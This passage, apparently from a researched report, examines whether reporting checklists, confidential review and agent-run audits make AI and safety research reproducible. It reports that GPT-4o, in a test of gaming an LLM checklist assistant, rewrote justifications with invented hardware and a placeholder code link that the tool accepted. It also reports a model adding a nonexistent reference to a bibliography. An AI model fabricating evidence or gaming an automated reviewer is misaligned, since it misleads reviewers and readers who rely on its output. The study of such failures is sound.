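| What happens to a claim that no outsider can review | It becomes context | It should match the evidence, but nothing limits it automatically |

The NeurIPS panel has a more useful job than Navaie's committee because it judges whether the evidence supports the claim. The committee decides only whether secrecy is justified, and leaves judging the evidence to whoever verifies the result. The lead researcher also votes on whether to keep their own evidence secret. The exception for dangerous information applies even to claims about deployment, where readers most need an outside check.

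Navaie's rules are better on accountability. The NeurIPS proposal would have panellists sign by role rather than by name, and it sets no date for reviewing a restriction, so material could stay secret long after it stopped being dangerous. A conference could easily combine the two by adding names and review dates to the NeurIPS version.

Neither lists contamination as a reason for withholding test items, so a team that wanted to keep harmless questions private to prevent contamination would have to argue for an exception.

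Both are still proposals, and no conference appears to have adopted either. The sixteen NeurIPS questions don't include S1 to S5, and the ICML, ICLR and AAAI rules contain no disclosure tiers. Navaie describes ECAISA as "not a validated intervention" and suggests a controlled trial with a conference, funder or laboratory.

### Would confidential review work?

Few people are qualified to review this evidence, and many of them have ties to the companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude academics who had received funding from a leading AI company in the past two years, and would bar panellists from reviewing anyone they had written a paper with in the past five years. But the proposal names METR as a possible host for confidential reviews, and critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff,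 that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and that it has close social ties to AI companies. METR itself discloses these ties.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* contains some evidence for this worry. METR acknowledges that needing good relationships with companies affected which redactions it contested. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. A NeurIPS panel would have more leverage, at least over a company that wanted its paper accepted, because the panel could say publicly that the evidence was inadequate.

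Confidential material can also leak. Under the NeurIPS proposal, panellists would work in a secure environment that logs access and forbids local copies. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) recommends similar controls, including time limits, for material such as adversarial prompts. According to *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its staff refer to unreleased models by codename.

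METR (2026) reports two security incidents. In March, somebody stole a key to its accounts for public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but calls both incidents near misses. A host that held CBRN prompts from several companies would be an even more attractive target than METR.

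Most authors would have little extra work. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that S1 would take minutes and a full inventory several hours. Confidential review would take 40 to 60 hours per paper, or roughly six to 12 hours for each panellist. For comparison, METR's November assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 1,100 hours. METR was investigating a much broader question, but the difference in hours suggests that a panel could check whether the evidence fits the claim, though it could rarely redo the experiment.

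ECAISA would cost more because major safety claims would need an independent attempt to break them. Navaie worries that this could shut out researchers with little money, and suggests that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety budgets for such work.

A company that dislikes the rules could publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review, and that a company's refusal to show its evidence even in confidence is itself informative. This is only partly convincing, because companies already make many of their safety claims in model reports rather than in peer-reviewed papers. Navaie accepts that a laboratory acting alone would be at a disadvantage, and proposes that regulators and government buyers also impose the requirements. Unlike NeurIPS, regulators and buyers could apply them to model reports.

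The hardest objection to answer is that companies could use danger as an excuse to hide embarrassing or commercially valuable information. Both proposals require a written reason for withholding, and ECAISA adds random audits. But outsiders may struggle to assess the reason. Anthropic told METR that its redactions to the November assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That could be a safety reason, a commercial one or both. METR also found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had cut, which would be a problem for any public log.

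Redaction can also make a claim look more certain than it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that a factor above two seemed plausible. Anthropic could have published this uncertainty without the underlying data, and the NeurIPS scope statement would require a similar disclosure.

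### The case for publishing more

Cotra, who works at METR, argued in September 2026 that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence about risk as they can, not just their conclusions. Cotra gives three reasons. Companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, which rarely contain enough detail for another company to copy them. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could join the debate over safety standards. And outsiders could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

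The third reason is also an objection to confidential panels. If a panel discloses only that it found a claim "adequately supported", readers can't tell whether the panel was rigorous or lenient. Cotra accepts that full openness isn't achievable, and notes that METR's own report on an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face described its methods but left out the prompts and code.

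Secrecy can also make the reviewers' own analysis worse. According to Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, the companies had redaction rights over the *Frontier Risk Report*, so for months only a small group at METR could discuss all the evidence. When the group could talk to other researchers, those researchers raised many new considerations. A panel of five to seven people bound by confidentiality agreements would have the same problem.

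Cotra's first reason conflicts with Anthropic's explanation for its redactions, since Cotra wants competitors to learn from the evidence and Anthropic wants to avoid helping them. A company can often publish how it tests for deception without revealing how it trains its models. Evidence about how fast its models are improving is much harder to publish without revealing training methods, because the best evidence may also show competitors how to catch up.

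## Does anyone check the answers?

Usually no one is required to check the answers. NeurIPS lets its reviewers ignore the checklist, and ARR's rule on missing section numbers only requires someone to see that the authors gave a number, not to read the section.

Many false answers would be easy to catch. A sceptical reviewer of the invented refusal study could try these checks, starting with the quickest:

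| Check | False answer it could catch |
|---|---|
| Read the section the checklist cites | "Yes, section 4 gives confidence intervals", when it gives none |
| Open the links | "Yes, we release the requests", when the file is missing |
| Count the refusals in the released verdicts | A 94% refusal rate that doesn't match the file |
| Run the judge model again on the saved answers | Verdicts that the judge doesn't repeat |
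| Send the requests to acme-4 again | Made-up answers, if Acme still offers the model |

The first three don't involve running any of the authors' code.

An answer of "N/A" is harder to check, because at NeurIPS it can mean either "not applicable" or "not available". A theorist with no experiments can write "N/A" under computing resources because there is nothing to report. A company that keeps its computing budget secret could write the same, although "No" would be more accurate. Anyone who counts answers across papers will put both in the same category, so the totals won't show that the company withheld information.

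### What got past reviewers in 2025

*NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) describes errors that were easier to check than most checklist answers. GPTZero examined more than 4,000 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025. In at least 53, it found references to works that don't exist or badly garbled references to real ones. GPTZero sells the tool it used, but says an employee checked every reference the tool flagged.

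Each paper had at least three reviewers, and NeurIPS had told them to flag invented references. The authors had also completed a mandatory checklist, but none of its questions covers whether references are real, so this case doesn't show whether the checklist works. Searching for a title takes seconds, while confirming that authors tuned their baseline as described could take days. If reviewers missed invented references, they probably miss many errors that are harder to check. They also have more to read, since main-track submissions rose from 12,343 in 2023 to 21,575 in 2025.

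Authors can include an invented reference without meaning to deceive anyone. In the blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research*, Jessica describes a friend who gave a language model a correct list of references to reformat just before a deadline. The model added a paper that didn't exist and named the friend as one of its authors. The NeurIPS board said that such errors don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content. Jessica replies that references are part of the evidence for a paper's claims, so conferences should treat invented ones as seriously as invented results.

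Authors could make the same mistake with the checklist itself. *CheckSupport* (Tripathi, Enwerem and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that takes an average of 12.5 seconds to choose a reporting checklist for a manuscript and fill it in. It got 88% of items right. At that rate, a sixteen-question checklist would contain about two wrong answers, and an author in a hurry might not notice them.

### The 2024 checklist assistant

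NeurIPS has tried using a language model to check the answers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that authors could use before submitting to the 2024 conference. For each of the 15 questions then on the checklist, GPT-4 received the author's answer and justification, the guidelines and the text of the paper. It returned comments and a score, which the tool showed to authors as "no concerns" or "needs improvement". Reviewers did not see the results.

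Authors volunteered 234 submissions, covering 184 different papers. The team received 539 responses to a survey before people used the tool, and 78 responses from 63 people to a second survey afterwards. Over 70% of those who answered the second survey found the tool useful, and a similar share planned to revise their paper or checklist. A later abstract by Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, *Use of an LLM as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, reports that 59 of 65 respondents had expected the tool to be useful, but 46 found it so.

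GPT-4 recommended improvements on at least eight of the 15 questions for every submission, and on 12 or more for over half of them. Of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 were about inaccuracy and 14 about excessive strictness. Many authors said it had recommended adding details that were already in the paper. It treated one author's thought experiment as a real experiment, and treated another paper as having human participants because it discussed "interpretability". It also ignored figures and links, and processed only the first 15,000 words of a long paper. Safety researchers often put their prompts in a long appendix, which may have fallen past that limit.

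Authors submitted 40 papers a second time. In 39 cases they had rewritten at least one justification, and in 22 they had changed at least one answer. Five changed "N/A" to "Yes" on whether they had documented new datasets or code, so some of the original "N/A" answers were probably wrong. More than half of the rewritten justifications had at least doubled in length. But Goldberg and colleagues compared only the checklists, so they couldn't tell how much the papers had improved. GPT-4 gave a higher score to only 13% of the rewritten justifications and a lower score to 5%.

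The team also tested whether authors could get better scores without improving the paper. They had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications in up to three rounds, using the tool's feedback after each one. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions, though the papers hadn't changed. Some of the new justifications may simply have been clearer, but others were false. GPT-4o described hardware that the authors had never mentioned and gave a placeholder web address for the code, and the tool accepted both. NeurIPS concluded that the assistant could help authors but "may be a poor substitute for human review".

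The survey results come from an unusual group of authors. NeurIPS received 17,491 papers that year, and the tool checked only about 1% of them. Its users had responded to a blog post, registered, and finished enough of a draft to try the tool before the deadline. They were probably more organised and more interested in AI assistance than most authors. Someone who had deliberately given false checklist answers had little reason to take part.

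Goldberg and colleagues looked for this kind of self-selection. People who registered but never submitted a paper had expected about as much from the tool as those who submitted one, and so had people who skipped the second survey. But all of them had volunteered, so the comparison doesn't show how volunteers differed from authors who ignored the blog post. The study also had no control group, and some authors might have expanded their answers before the deadline even without the tool.

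### Can newer models tell?

A newer model has also accepted false checklist answers. *Analysis of Results in the ML Research Field* (Opritoiu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, tested Gemini 3.0 Flash on papers with altered checklists. In eight of the ten papers whose checklists linked to code that didn't exist, the model took its evidence from the checklist and ignored the main text. When told in capital letters to check for itself, it still consulted the checklist, but it was more critical and reached the right verdict in 24 of 30 cases overall. The only reliable fix was to delete the checklist before giving the model the paper.

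The model was better at finding information in papers than at predicting whether their results could be reproduced. On 76 NeurIPS papers, it agreed with human readers 96% of the time on whether the paper gave its experimental settings, 80% on computing resources and 79% on access to code and data. It correctly predicted the outcome of only 14 of 40 attempts to reproduce published papers. Opritoiu chose this model partly because it was free. It couldn't open links or run code, and a stronger model that could might do much better.

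Even if every checklist answer is true, the experiment may be badly designed. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models notice design flaws. The researchers took experiment designs from highly rated papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, then had a language model add one flaw to each, such as an unfair comparison or a leak of test data. The typical edit changed 2% of the text. They showed models 1,858 pairs of original and flawed designs, each pair in both orders, and asked which design was sounder.

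Opus 5, one of the two best models, chose the original in both orders for 78% of the pairs, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. But reviewers normally see only one version of an experiment. When Opus 5 scored the designs separately in a sample of 1,000 pairs, it rated the original higher only about 69% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

In some of the errors most relevant to checklists, models preferred a flawed design because its description was more detailed or more open. One model excused a leak because it was "explicitly disclosed which is preferable to an unspecified procedure". A reviewer who thought this way would give a refusal study high marks for carefully describing its judge model, even if that model counted apologies as refusals.

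The scores may understate what the models can do, because Ebadian and colleagues removed the easiest pairs. Human experts also reviewed a sample, and the team estimated from it that 86% of the pairs were valid, so some choices scored as wrong may have been reasonable. However, checking a real paper could be harder, because it may have several flaws and comes without a corrected copy for comparison. Two of the authors work at Anthropic, which makes the top two models.

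Models did better on a harder subset when told that one design contained a flaw. A conference that uses a model to screen papers should therefore ask it to look for specific flaws, such as data leakage, and not just ask whether the study is sound.

### When somebody runs the code

In *artefact review*, people inspect the code and data behind a paper, and often run the code. The ACM awards separate badges for artefacts that are available, artefacts that work, and results that someone else has reproduced. At OSDI '26, a computer systems conference, USENIX reviews whether artefacts are available, which doesn't require anyone to confirm the results.

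According to ACM CAIS's *Artifact Evaluation*, artefact review is usually optional and happens after acceptance, as at OSDI and at ACM CAIS 2026, a conference on AI agents. Authors who know their code doesn't work can therefore decline review. In *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) credit 15 years of artefact review with making software engineering research much more reproducible, but review is slow, and they warn that running and debugging code by hand takes more and more effort as submissions grow.

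STAI-X 2026, a much smaller conference, made the checks compulsory and had AI agents do most of the work. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) reports the results for its 36 papers. For each experimental table or figure, authors filled in a checklist row with the command that produces it, the expected output and running time, and how much of the result others could reproduce from the released files. An agent then spent up to 30 minutes per result running the code and comparing the output with the paper. A second agent checked the first one's findings, and people decided which problems to raise with the authors. The conference wouldn't publish a paper until its authors had resolved those problems.

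The agents got fresh output for 48 of the 133 tables and figures, sometimes from a reduced version of the experiment. For 68, a full rerun would have needed more time or computing power than was available. The reviewers raised 20 problems with ten research teams. Fourteen involved missing code, nine in a single paper whose authors had listed several of the missing scripts as available. Those authors supplied the scripts and corrected their checklist. All ten teams updated their code, and the organisers closed all 20 issues. In six cases, the agent had confirmed only that the missing code was now there, so the results remained unverified.

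Dong and colleagues then audited the same ten papers again, three times with the authors' checklists and three times with blank ones. The agents called for action from the authors in 58% of their assessments with completed checklists and 72% with blank ones. Some of the difference shows that the completed checklists were useful, because authors had explained limitations that would otherwise look like faults.

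But a checklist can also lead an agent to miss a problem. One team wrote in its checklist that a table should be built from saved results, and all three agents that saw the checklist built it that way without rerunning the experiment. An agent with a blank checklist traced the numbers to the code that generated the data and found that the code used a different threshold from the paper's. In another case, only the agents with the completed checklist asked for a missing script, because the authors had promised it. Auditing each paper once with the checklist and once without would be more likely to catch both kinds of problem, but would cost about twice as much.

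Agents also make mistakes. At STAI-X, one reported that a calculation was missing when it was elsewhere in the code, and a human reviewer had to correct the report. In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid describes a larger effort in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from ICML 2026. An automated judge marked at least one claim as false or contested in 23% of the papers, but independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers. Dong and colleagues report that the organisers withdrew one accusation after discovering that the reproduction had compared running times in different units. A failed check is a good reason to question the authors, but it isn't enough to conclude that they were wrong.

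### Making false answers risky

Navaie's ECAISA proposal includes several safeguards against authors who fill in forms without doing the work.

With random audits, conferences and funders would check a random sample of accepted papers against what their authors said they had released, then publish the overall results. If a conference audited 5% of papers, someone who lied would have at most a 5% chance of getting caught, so the penalty would have to be severe. NeurIPS accepted about 5,300 main-track papers in 2025, so a 5% audit would cover about 265. The repeat audits at STAI-X typically took 40 minutes per paper, and at that rate the agents would need roughly 180 hours. People would then have to review the findings, which would probably cost more than running the agents.

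Random selection would also avoid the self-selection problem and allow an estimate for the whole conference, which the 2024 volunteers couldn't provide. If auditors found a false answer in 10 of 100 randomly chosen papers, the share of all the conference's papers with a false answer would probably be between 6% and 17%.

Under verification by lottery, an independent team would try to reproduce or break a fixed share of major safety claims. Navaie argues that a lottery stops laboratories from avoiding verification by presenting their strongest claims as less important. But the lottery covers only the top two tiers of claims, so a laboratory could still escape it by putting a claim in a lower tier, unless somebody checks the tiers. Verification is also far more expensive than an audit, particularly if the team has to pay for access to a closed model.

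Authors would publish a hash of each important file so they couldn't fix the code unnoticed before an audit. This takes almost no effort. They would also keep a public page where anyone could report errors and see the authors' replies. Somebody would have to maintain the page for years, and some of the reports would be mistaken, like the one about running times at ICML.

Badges are a reward rather than a threat, but a reader could easily mistake a badge showing that code is available for proof that the results are right. Navaie also acknowledges that a well-funded organisation could produce convincing but hollow paperwork. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations substantively, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team test of its main claim. One person coded the papers, and the sample is small enough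 that the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28%.

Audits are hardest when a safety paper depends on a closed model. If Acme withdrew acme-4, auditors could run only the first four checks on the refusal study, and the study could pass all four even if its answers were made up.

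## Do checklists make research more reproducible?

A compulsory checklist can get authors to report more, but there is much less evidence that it makes their results repeatable. Studies of the question measure different outcomes. For the invented refusal study, a checklist could succeed in any of four ways:

- The paper reports more. It now gives the dated model version and the judge's prompt.
- The authors share more. They release the requests, answers and code.
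- The result reruns. A stranger who runs the code on acme-4 also gets about 94%.
- The conclusion holds. Another team writes new harmful requests, scores the answers its own way, and finds that acme-4 still refuses nearly all of them.

Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next, since a rerun repeats any bug in the original code.

The studies also differ in whether they can show that a checklist caused a change. If authors share more code after a conference adopts a checklist, the cause may be the checklist, another rule that arrived the same year, or a habit that was already spreading. Randomly assigning some papers to the checklist would rule out the other explanations, but the machine-learning studies didn't do that.

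### What changed at NeurIPS in 2019

At NeurIPS, the share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019, the first year in which every submission needed a checklist. But as Pineau and colleagues explain, the checklist was one of three changes. NeurIPS also told authors that it expected code with the final version of any paper presenting a new algorithm, though it didn't require it. The third change was a reproducibility challenge, in which volunteers tried to repeat the results of accepted papers and published what they found.

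A comparison with ICML suggests that the checklist wasn't the main cause. ICML didn't adopt a version of it until 2020, but 67% of its accepted papers already had code in 2019, when it strongly encouraged authors to submit code. A conference could evidently come close to 74% without this checklist. Pineau and colleagues give no ICML figure for 2018, however, so the size of any rise there is unclear.

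The reproducibility challenge doesn't show whether the checklist made results more reproducible. Volunteers signed up to reproduce 173 papers, and NeurIPS reviewers assessed 84 of their reports. But the volunteers chose their own papers, and there was no comparable group of papers without a checklist. Pineau and colleagues also found that most of the reports were too nuanced to reduce to a reproducibility score.

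Checklist answers are an unreliable measure of code sharing. About 40% of authors said they had supplied code with their initial submission, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5% of those papers. Some of the remaining papers may have included code that no reviewer noticed.

The answers did reveal a gap in the research. Researchers marked error bars as not applicable for 36% of submissions, although only 9% of all submissions were mainly theoretical and researchers claimed to define their measures clearly in 87%. Revealing a habit like this through a checklist does not necessarily change it.

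Reviewers reported in 5,298 reviews that code was available, in 2,255 that they had looked at it, and in 1,315 that they had found it useful. They weren't asked to rerun the experiments, so these figures show that sharing code can help reviewers, but not that the results were correct.

### Ten thousand NLP checklists

Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed the checklists for 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. To estimate how reporting had changed, they compared the answers for accepted papers with the fifty papers from 2018 that the *Show Your Work* team had checked by hand. Reporting appeared to have risen on eight of the ten items the two sets shared.

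In this comparison, researchers read the older papers, while authors described the newer ones themselves. Suppose that half of all papers gave a particular detail both before and after the checklist, and that authors overstated it as much as the NeurIPS reviewers' figures suggest they overstated their code. The rate would then appear to rise from 50% to 70% when nothing had changed. Magnusson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures probably overestimate reporting, and call the result evidence of a *possible* increase.

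The answers then stayed almost the same from one conference to the next. The average difference between conferences was never more than 2.2 percentage points, excluding a few items affected by changes in the form. If the checklist improved reporting, the improvement came at once and did not grow afterwards.

Papers with more "yes" answers on the checklist were more likely to be accepted, except that papers that answered "yes" to every question did worse than the trend predicted. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of those authors were clicking through the form. The trend doesn't show that the checklist improved any papers, since careful researchers probably both report more and do better work.

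For two of the conferences, reviewers also rated how easily others could reproduce each paper, from 1 to 5. Papers whose authors claimed to link to code scored 0.30 points higher than those whose authors said they didn't, the largest gap for any item. But these ratings were guesses, since nobody reran the experiments, and a rushed reviewer could be impressed by a link that didn't work. Acceptance rates were nearly the same with and without code, so authors gained little by sharing it.

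### Public answers, careless answers

Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing the completed checklists so that readers could hold authors to them. EMNLP did this for its 2025 papers, which let Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analyse 3,214 ARR checklists in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*

As far as Jinnath and Zhao know, the researchers who submitted these papers expected their answers to become public, but many still took little care. In the main track, 281 of 1,809 checklists (15.5%, though the paper's abstract gives 6%) contained at least one contradiction, such as answering "No" to using or creating any artefacts and then "Yes" to documenting them. About 45% of the explanations for a "No" were blank or at most ten words long. Of the researchers who answered "No" to having discussed potential risks, 17% gave no reason.

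Word counts are a crude measure of effort. For example, "We trained no models" is only four words long, but it is a good reason for not reporting a training budget. The contradictions are harder to excuse, though the form could prevent most of them by disabling the follow-up questions when an author answers "No" to the main one, as Jinnath and Zhao recommend.

The sections that authors cited in their checklists didn't always answer the questions either. One checklist contained more than 40 references to fewer than five sections. Some authors cited their limitations section as their discussion of risks, though it covered only technical shortcomings.

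Jinnath and Zhao had no earlier set of private ARR checklists for comparison, so publishing the checklists may have helped somewhat. Because their study measures how authors filled in the checklists, it can't show whether the papers reported more or whether anyone could repeat the results.

### A randomised trial in animal research

Biologists have tested a checklist in a randomised controlled trial. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) ran the trial with the journal *PLOS ONE* and reported it in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines*. ARRIVE is a reporting guideline for animal experiments, first published in 2010.

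Between March and June 2015, the team randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts to two groups. One group went through the journal's normal process, and authors in the other also received an email asking them to complete an ARRIVE checklist and give the page where the manuscript covered each item. Authors, editors and reviewers didn't know about the trial. Trained assessors, who didn't know which group each paper was in, then checked the 672 accepted papers against the guideline's 38 subitems.

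No paper in either group satisfied all 38 subitems. The typical paper satisfied 36.8% of the relevant subitems without the request and 39.5% with it, a difference of about one subitem. The only statistically significant improvement was in descriptions of how the animals were kept, such as their food and lighting, which appeared in 52% of papers without the request and 74% with it.

This trial can show cause, and the effect it found was small. It doesn't rule out smaller effects on the other 37 subitems, because Hair and colleagues designed it to detect increases of around 20 percentage points on a single subitem. They thought anything much smaller wouldn't justify the extra work for authors. Reporting rose on 29 of the 38 subitems, fell on six and stayed the same on three, which suggests a slight improvement across much of the checklist. But most of the increases were only a few points, and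 subitems from the same paper aren't independent, so the 29 increases can't be treated as separate successes.

The request also increased the time a typical manuscript took to reach an academic editor from nine days to 13, partly because the journal was waiting for authors to return the form.

### Why did the Nature journals do better?

*Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research improve reporting?* (2019) found a much larger effect. In May 2013, the Nature journals began requiring a checklist from authors revising life-science manuscripts. Researchers compared papers submitted before and after the change, and matched them with papers on similar topics in other publishers' journals.

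They focused on four details readers need to judge an animal experiment: whether the researchers assigned animals to groups at random, whether they knew which group an animal was in, how they chose the number of animals, and whether they excluded any from the analysis. In the Nature journals, the share of animal studies that reported all four rose from 0 of 203 to 31 of 189 (16.4%). In the other journals, it went from 1 of 164 to 1 of 189.

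| | *PLOS ONE* trial | Nature journals study |
|---|---|---|
| When authors received the checklist | At submission | During revision |
| What happened if they ignored it | A second request, then normal review | Completion was mandatory |
| Length | 38 subitems | 10 items |
| Papers reporting all four details | 1.5% without the request, 0.9% with it | 0% before, 16.4% after |
| Can the design show cause? | Yes | Less securely, because nobody assigned papers at random |

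The matched papers make it unlikely that the whole field was improving at the same rate. They can't rule out the effect of other changes at the Nature journals, since the checklist was part of a wider change in editorial policy. A smaller study has the same weakness. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* compared 80 animal studies in *Nature* and in *Cell*, which had no checklist. Between 2013 and 2015, reporting of random assignment, blinding and sample-size calculations improved at least three times as much in *Nature* as in *Cell*. This agrees with the larger study, but because it examines the same policy, it adds less than a test at a different publisher would.

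Much of the gain at the Nature journals came from authors admitting what they hadn't done. The share of animal studies that reported blinding the researchers rose from 4% to 23%. Among the rest, the share that mentioned blinding rose from under 2% to 55%. Stating that the investigators were not blinded helps readers judge a study, but it doesn't improve the experiment. The assessors gave papers credit for stating either that researchers were blinded or that they weren't, because they were measuring reporting.

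The *PLOS ONE* request may have done so little because nobody compared the completed forms with the manuscripts, and authors who ignored two requests still went on to peer review. An author could write "page 7" beside an item that page 7 didn't cover, without consequence. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies*, a nationwide study, suggests that this is a real problem. Only 18 of its 250 papers from 2018 claimed to follow ARRIVE, and none of the 18 came close to full compliance. Three included a completed checklist, and the answers didn't always match the paper.

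Authors also received the *PLOS ONE* checklist after finishing the experiment and writing the manuscript. The one detail that clearly improved was not embarrassing to report and was easy to add at that stage, since most laboratories can look up what they fed their mice. Authors can't blind an investigator after the experiment, and they may fear that admitting they didn't will get the paper rejected. Authors revising a paper for *Nature* can't add blinding either, but they have a strong reason to give the editor whatever the journal requires.

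Pineau and colleagues cite the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, which has reduced deaths and complications. A surgical team reads that checklist in the operating theatre, when it can still act on a missing item, but researchers get most reporting checklists too late to do the same.

A checklist's length may matter too. Hair and colleagues suggest starting with a few important items and wording them so that two people will agree on whether a paper satisfies them. Their trained assessors agreed almost perfectly on whether a title named the species, but they agreed slightly less often than chance would predict on whether a paper stated the unit of analysis for at least one statistical test. A journal can't fairly enforce an item on which trained assessors disagree this much.

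The two studies can't show which of these differences was decisive, because the journals differed in all of them. Some other evidence supports enforcement. Hair and colleagues cite earlier evidence that checking papers against a guideline during peer review improves reporting. At STAI-X, the small conference that refused to publish papers until authors had fixed the problems its agents found, all ten affected teams updated their code.

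### When shared code doesn't rerun

Neither animal study measured whether anyone could repeat an experiment. Research on language models offers some direct evidence on this, but none of it comes from testing a checklist.

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) is the review of 85 articles described earlier. Eighteen articles that used OpenAI's models seemed complete, but only five of these could be run, and none reproduced fully. Thirty-five of the 85 gave no code or data, and another 15 gave material too incomplete to recover.

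The team never got as far as testing 80 of the 85 sets of results, so its findings don't show that all 85 were wrong. It also didn't ask the original authors for help, which might have allowed it to reproduce some of them.

For each of the five studies, the team ran all or part of the experiment up to 30 times and calculated the range in which 95% of results should fall. The team counted the published figure as reproducible if it was inside that range.

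| What the study tested | How the published results fared |
|---|---|
| Translating computer code | Both repeated results failed; success from Python fell from 80% to between 46% and 55% |
| Summarising code | No result fell inside the range |
| Writing text-search patterns | 5 of 26 results fell inside the range |
| Finding security flaws in code | About two-thirds fell inside the range |
| Sorting entries in software logs | 25 of 32 fell inside the range |

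The method can count a result as reproduced just because the test is noisy. In the study of security flaws, one measure of accuracy varied from 50% to 82% between runs of the same test, and a published figure can easily fall inside a range that wide. When results are stable, the method can also reject a figure over a tiny difference. In the log study, some published figures failed because they were a few hundredths below a very narrow range.

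The code-translation study shows why the model identifier matters. The article listed the model only as GPT-4, so the team repeating the study had to pick a version. Without the original version, nobody can tell whether the success rate fell because the first figure was a fluke, the new team made a mistake, or the new team tested a different model.

Most of the obstacles were unrelated to language models. Of the 18 apparently complete articles, six lacked necessary files, six had problems with unspecified versions of other software, and five had faults in the code. The only obstacle specific to commercial models was that five articles used models that OpenAI had since withdrawn. A good checklist could have caught the missing files and unspecified versions, and somebody who ran the code would have caught its faults, but neither would have kept OpenAI's old models available.

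Many of the 85 articles left out details. Only 29 gave the temperature, and only 50 described their prompts or prompt templates. Eight didn't name a specific model, writing just "ChatGPT" or "LLM". Angermeir and colleagues found no sign that studies with better practices, such as naming a dated version or comparing several models, reproduced more successfully, but five studies are far too few to detect such a link unless it is very strong.

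An outside check of the material didn't reliably predict success either. Some of the articles had an ACM badge for reusable artefacts, meaning reviewers had judged the material complete and documented well enough for others to use. About a year later, half of those articles didn't meet the badge's requirements. Angermeir and colleagues couldn't tell whether they ever had, but most of the files hadn't changed since the conferences.

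### What safety papers disclose

None of these studies tests whether a checklist improves safety papers. The research on safety papers describes what they disclose, mostly from small samples.

Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five good practices. Nine papers discussed their limitations, four tested worst-case or adversarial behaviour, only one met the standard for transparency, only one met the standard for complete reporting, and none cited independent verification. The four papers with worst-case tests were all about red-teaming or robustness, where such tests are the subject of the research. None of the six papers on training from human feedback or on the inner workings of models included one.

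These figures are very uncertain because they come from only ten papers. The true share that meets the transparency standard could be anywhere from 2% to 40%. The person who did all the coding also designed the code of practice that the results support. Navaie discloses this and has registered a larger study of at least 30 papers, with a second person coding each one.

Navaie also scored eight influential papers against the eight ECAISA principles, giving 0 if a practice was absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if the paper met the principle. Every paper got 0 for full reporting and disclosure of conflicts, and 0 for keeping a structured account of uncertainty. Most did better at matching their claims to their evidence. A second person scored three of the papers and agreed with Navaie's scores 83% of the time.

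The audit's text states that independent verification also scored near zero in every group of papers, but the published averages don't support this. The two red-teaming papers got 0. The other six averaged between 0.75 and 1, depending on the field, so all eight papers together scored 5 out of a possible 16 points. No paper in the ten-paper pilot cited an independent check. The results probably differ because the audit also gives credit under this principle for releasing the materials that a replicator would need.

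Navaie chose the eight papers as illustrations and describes the audit as a test of whether the scoring system is workable. The audit can't show how common these practices are in the field. It also can't show whether ECAISA would improve them, since no authors had been asked to follow it.

### Companies disclose less, by one measure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on what they disclose about their models, much as if an outsider had filled in a checklist for each one. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that the average score in 2025 was 40 out of 100, and that a weighted average for flagship developers had fallen nine points in a year. Six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero for information about the model itself. None adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its test data.

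The scores fell in the same period that twelve leading companies published or updated their safety frameworks, so companies can publish more about safety while giving outsiders less information about their models. Public scoring may still be useful, because companies might have disclosed even less without it.

Vishwarupe and colleagues give Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, as an example. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute, published their own evaluations. Outsiders still couldn't reproduce the main safety claims, because Anthropic had redacted important sections of the risk assessment and relied heavily on internal methods. Vishwarupe and colleagues chose this case because it was the most cooperative disclosure they could find.

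Companies can also design tests to be easier to repeat. According to the same paper, Anthropic ran one evaluation on a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents that people had verified, to make the evaluation reproducible. If a model searches the live web instead, the pages may have changed by the time somebody repeats the test, and a checklist completed afterwards can't fix that.

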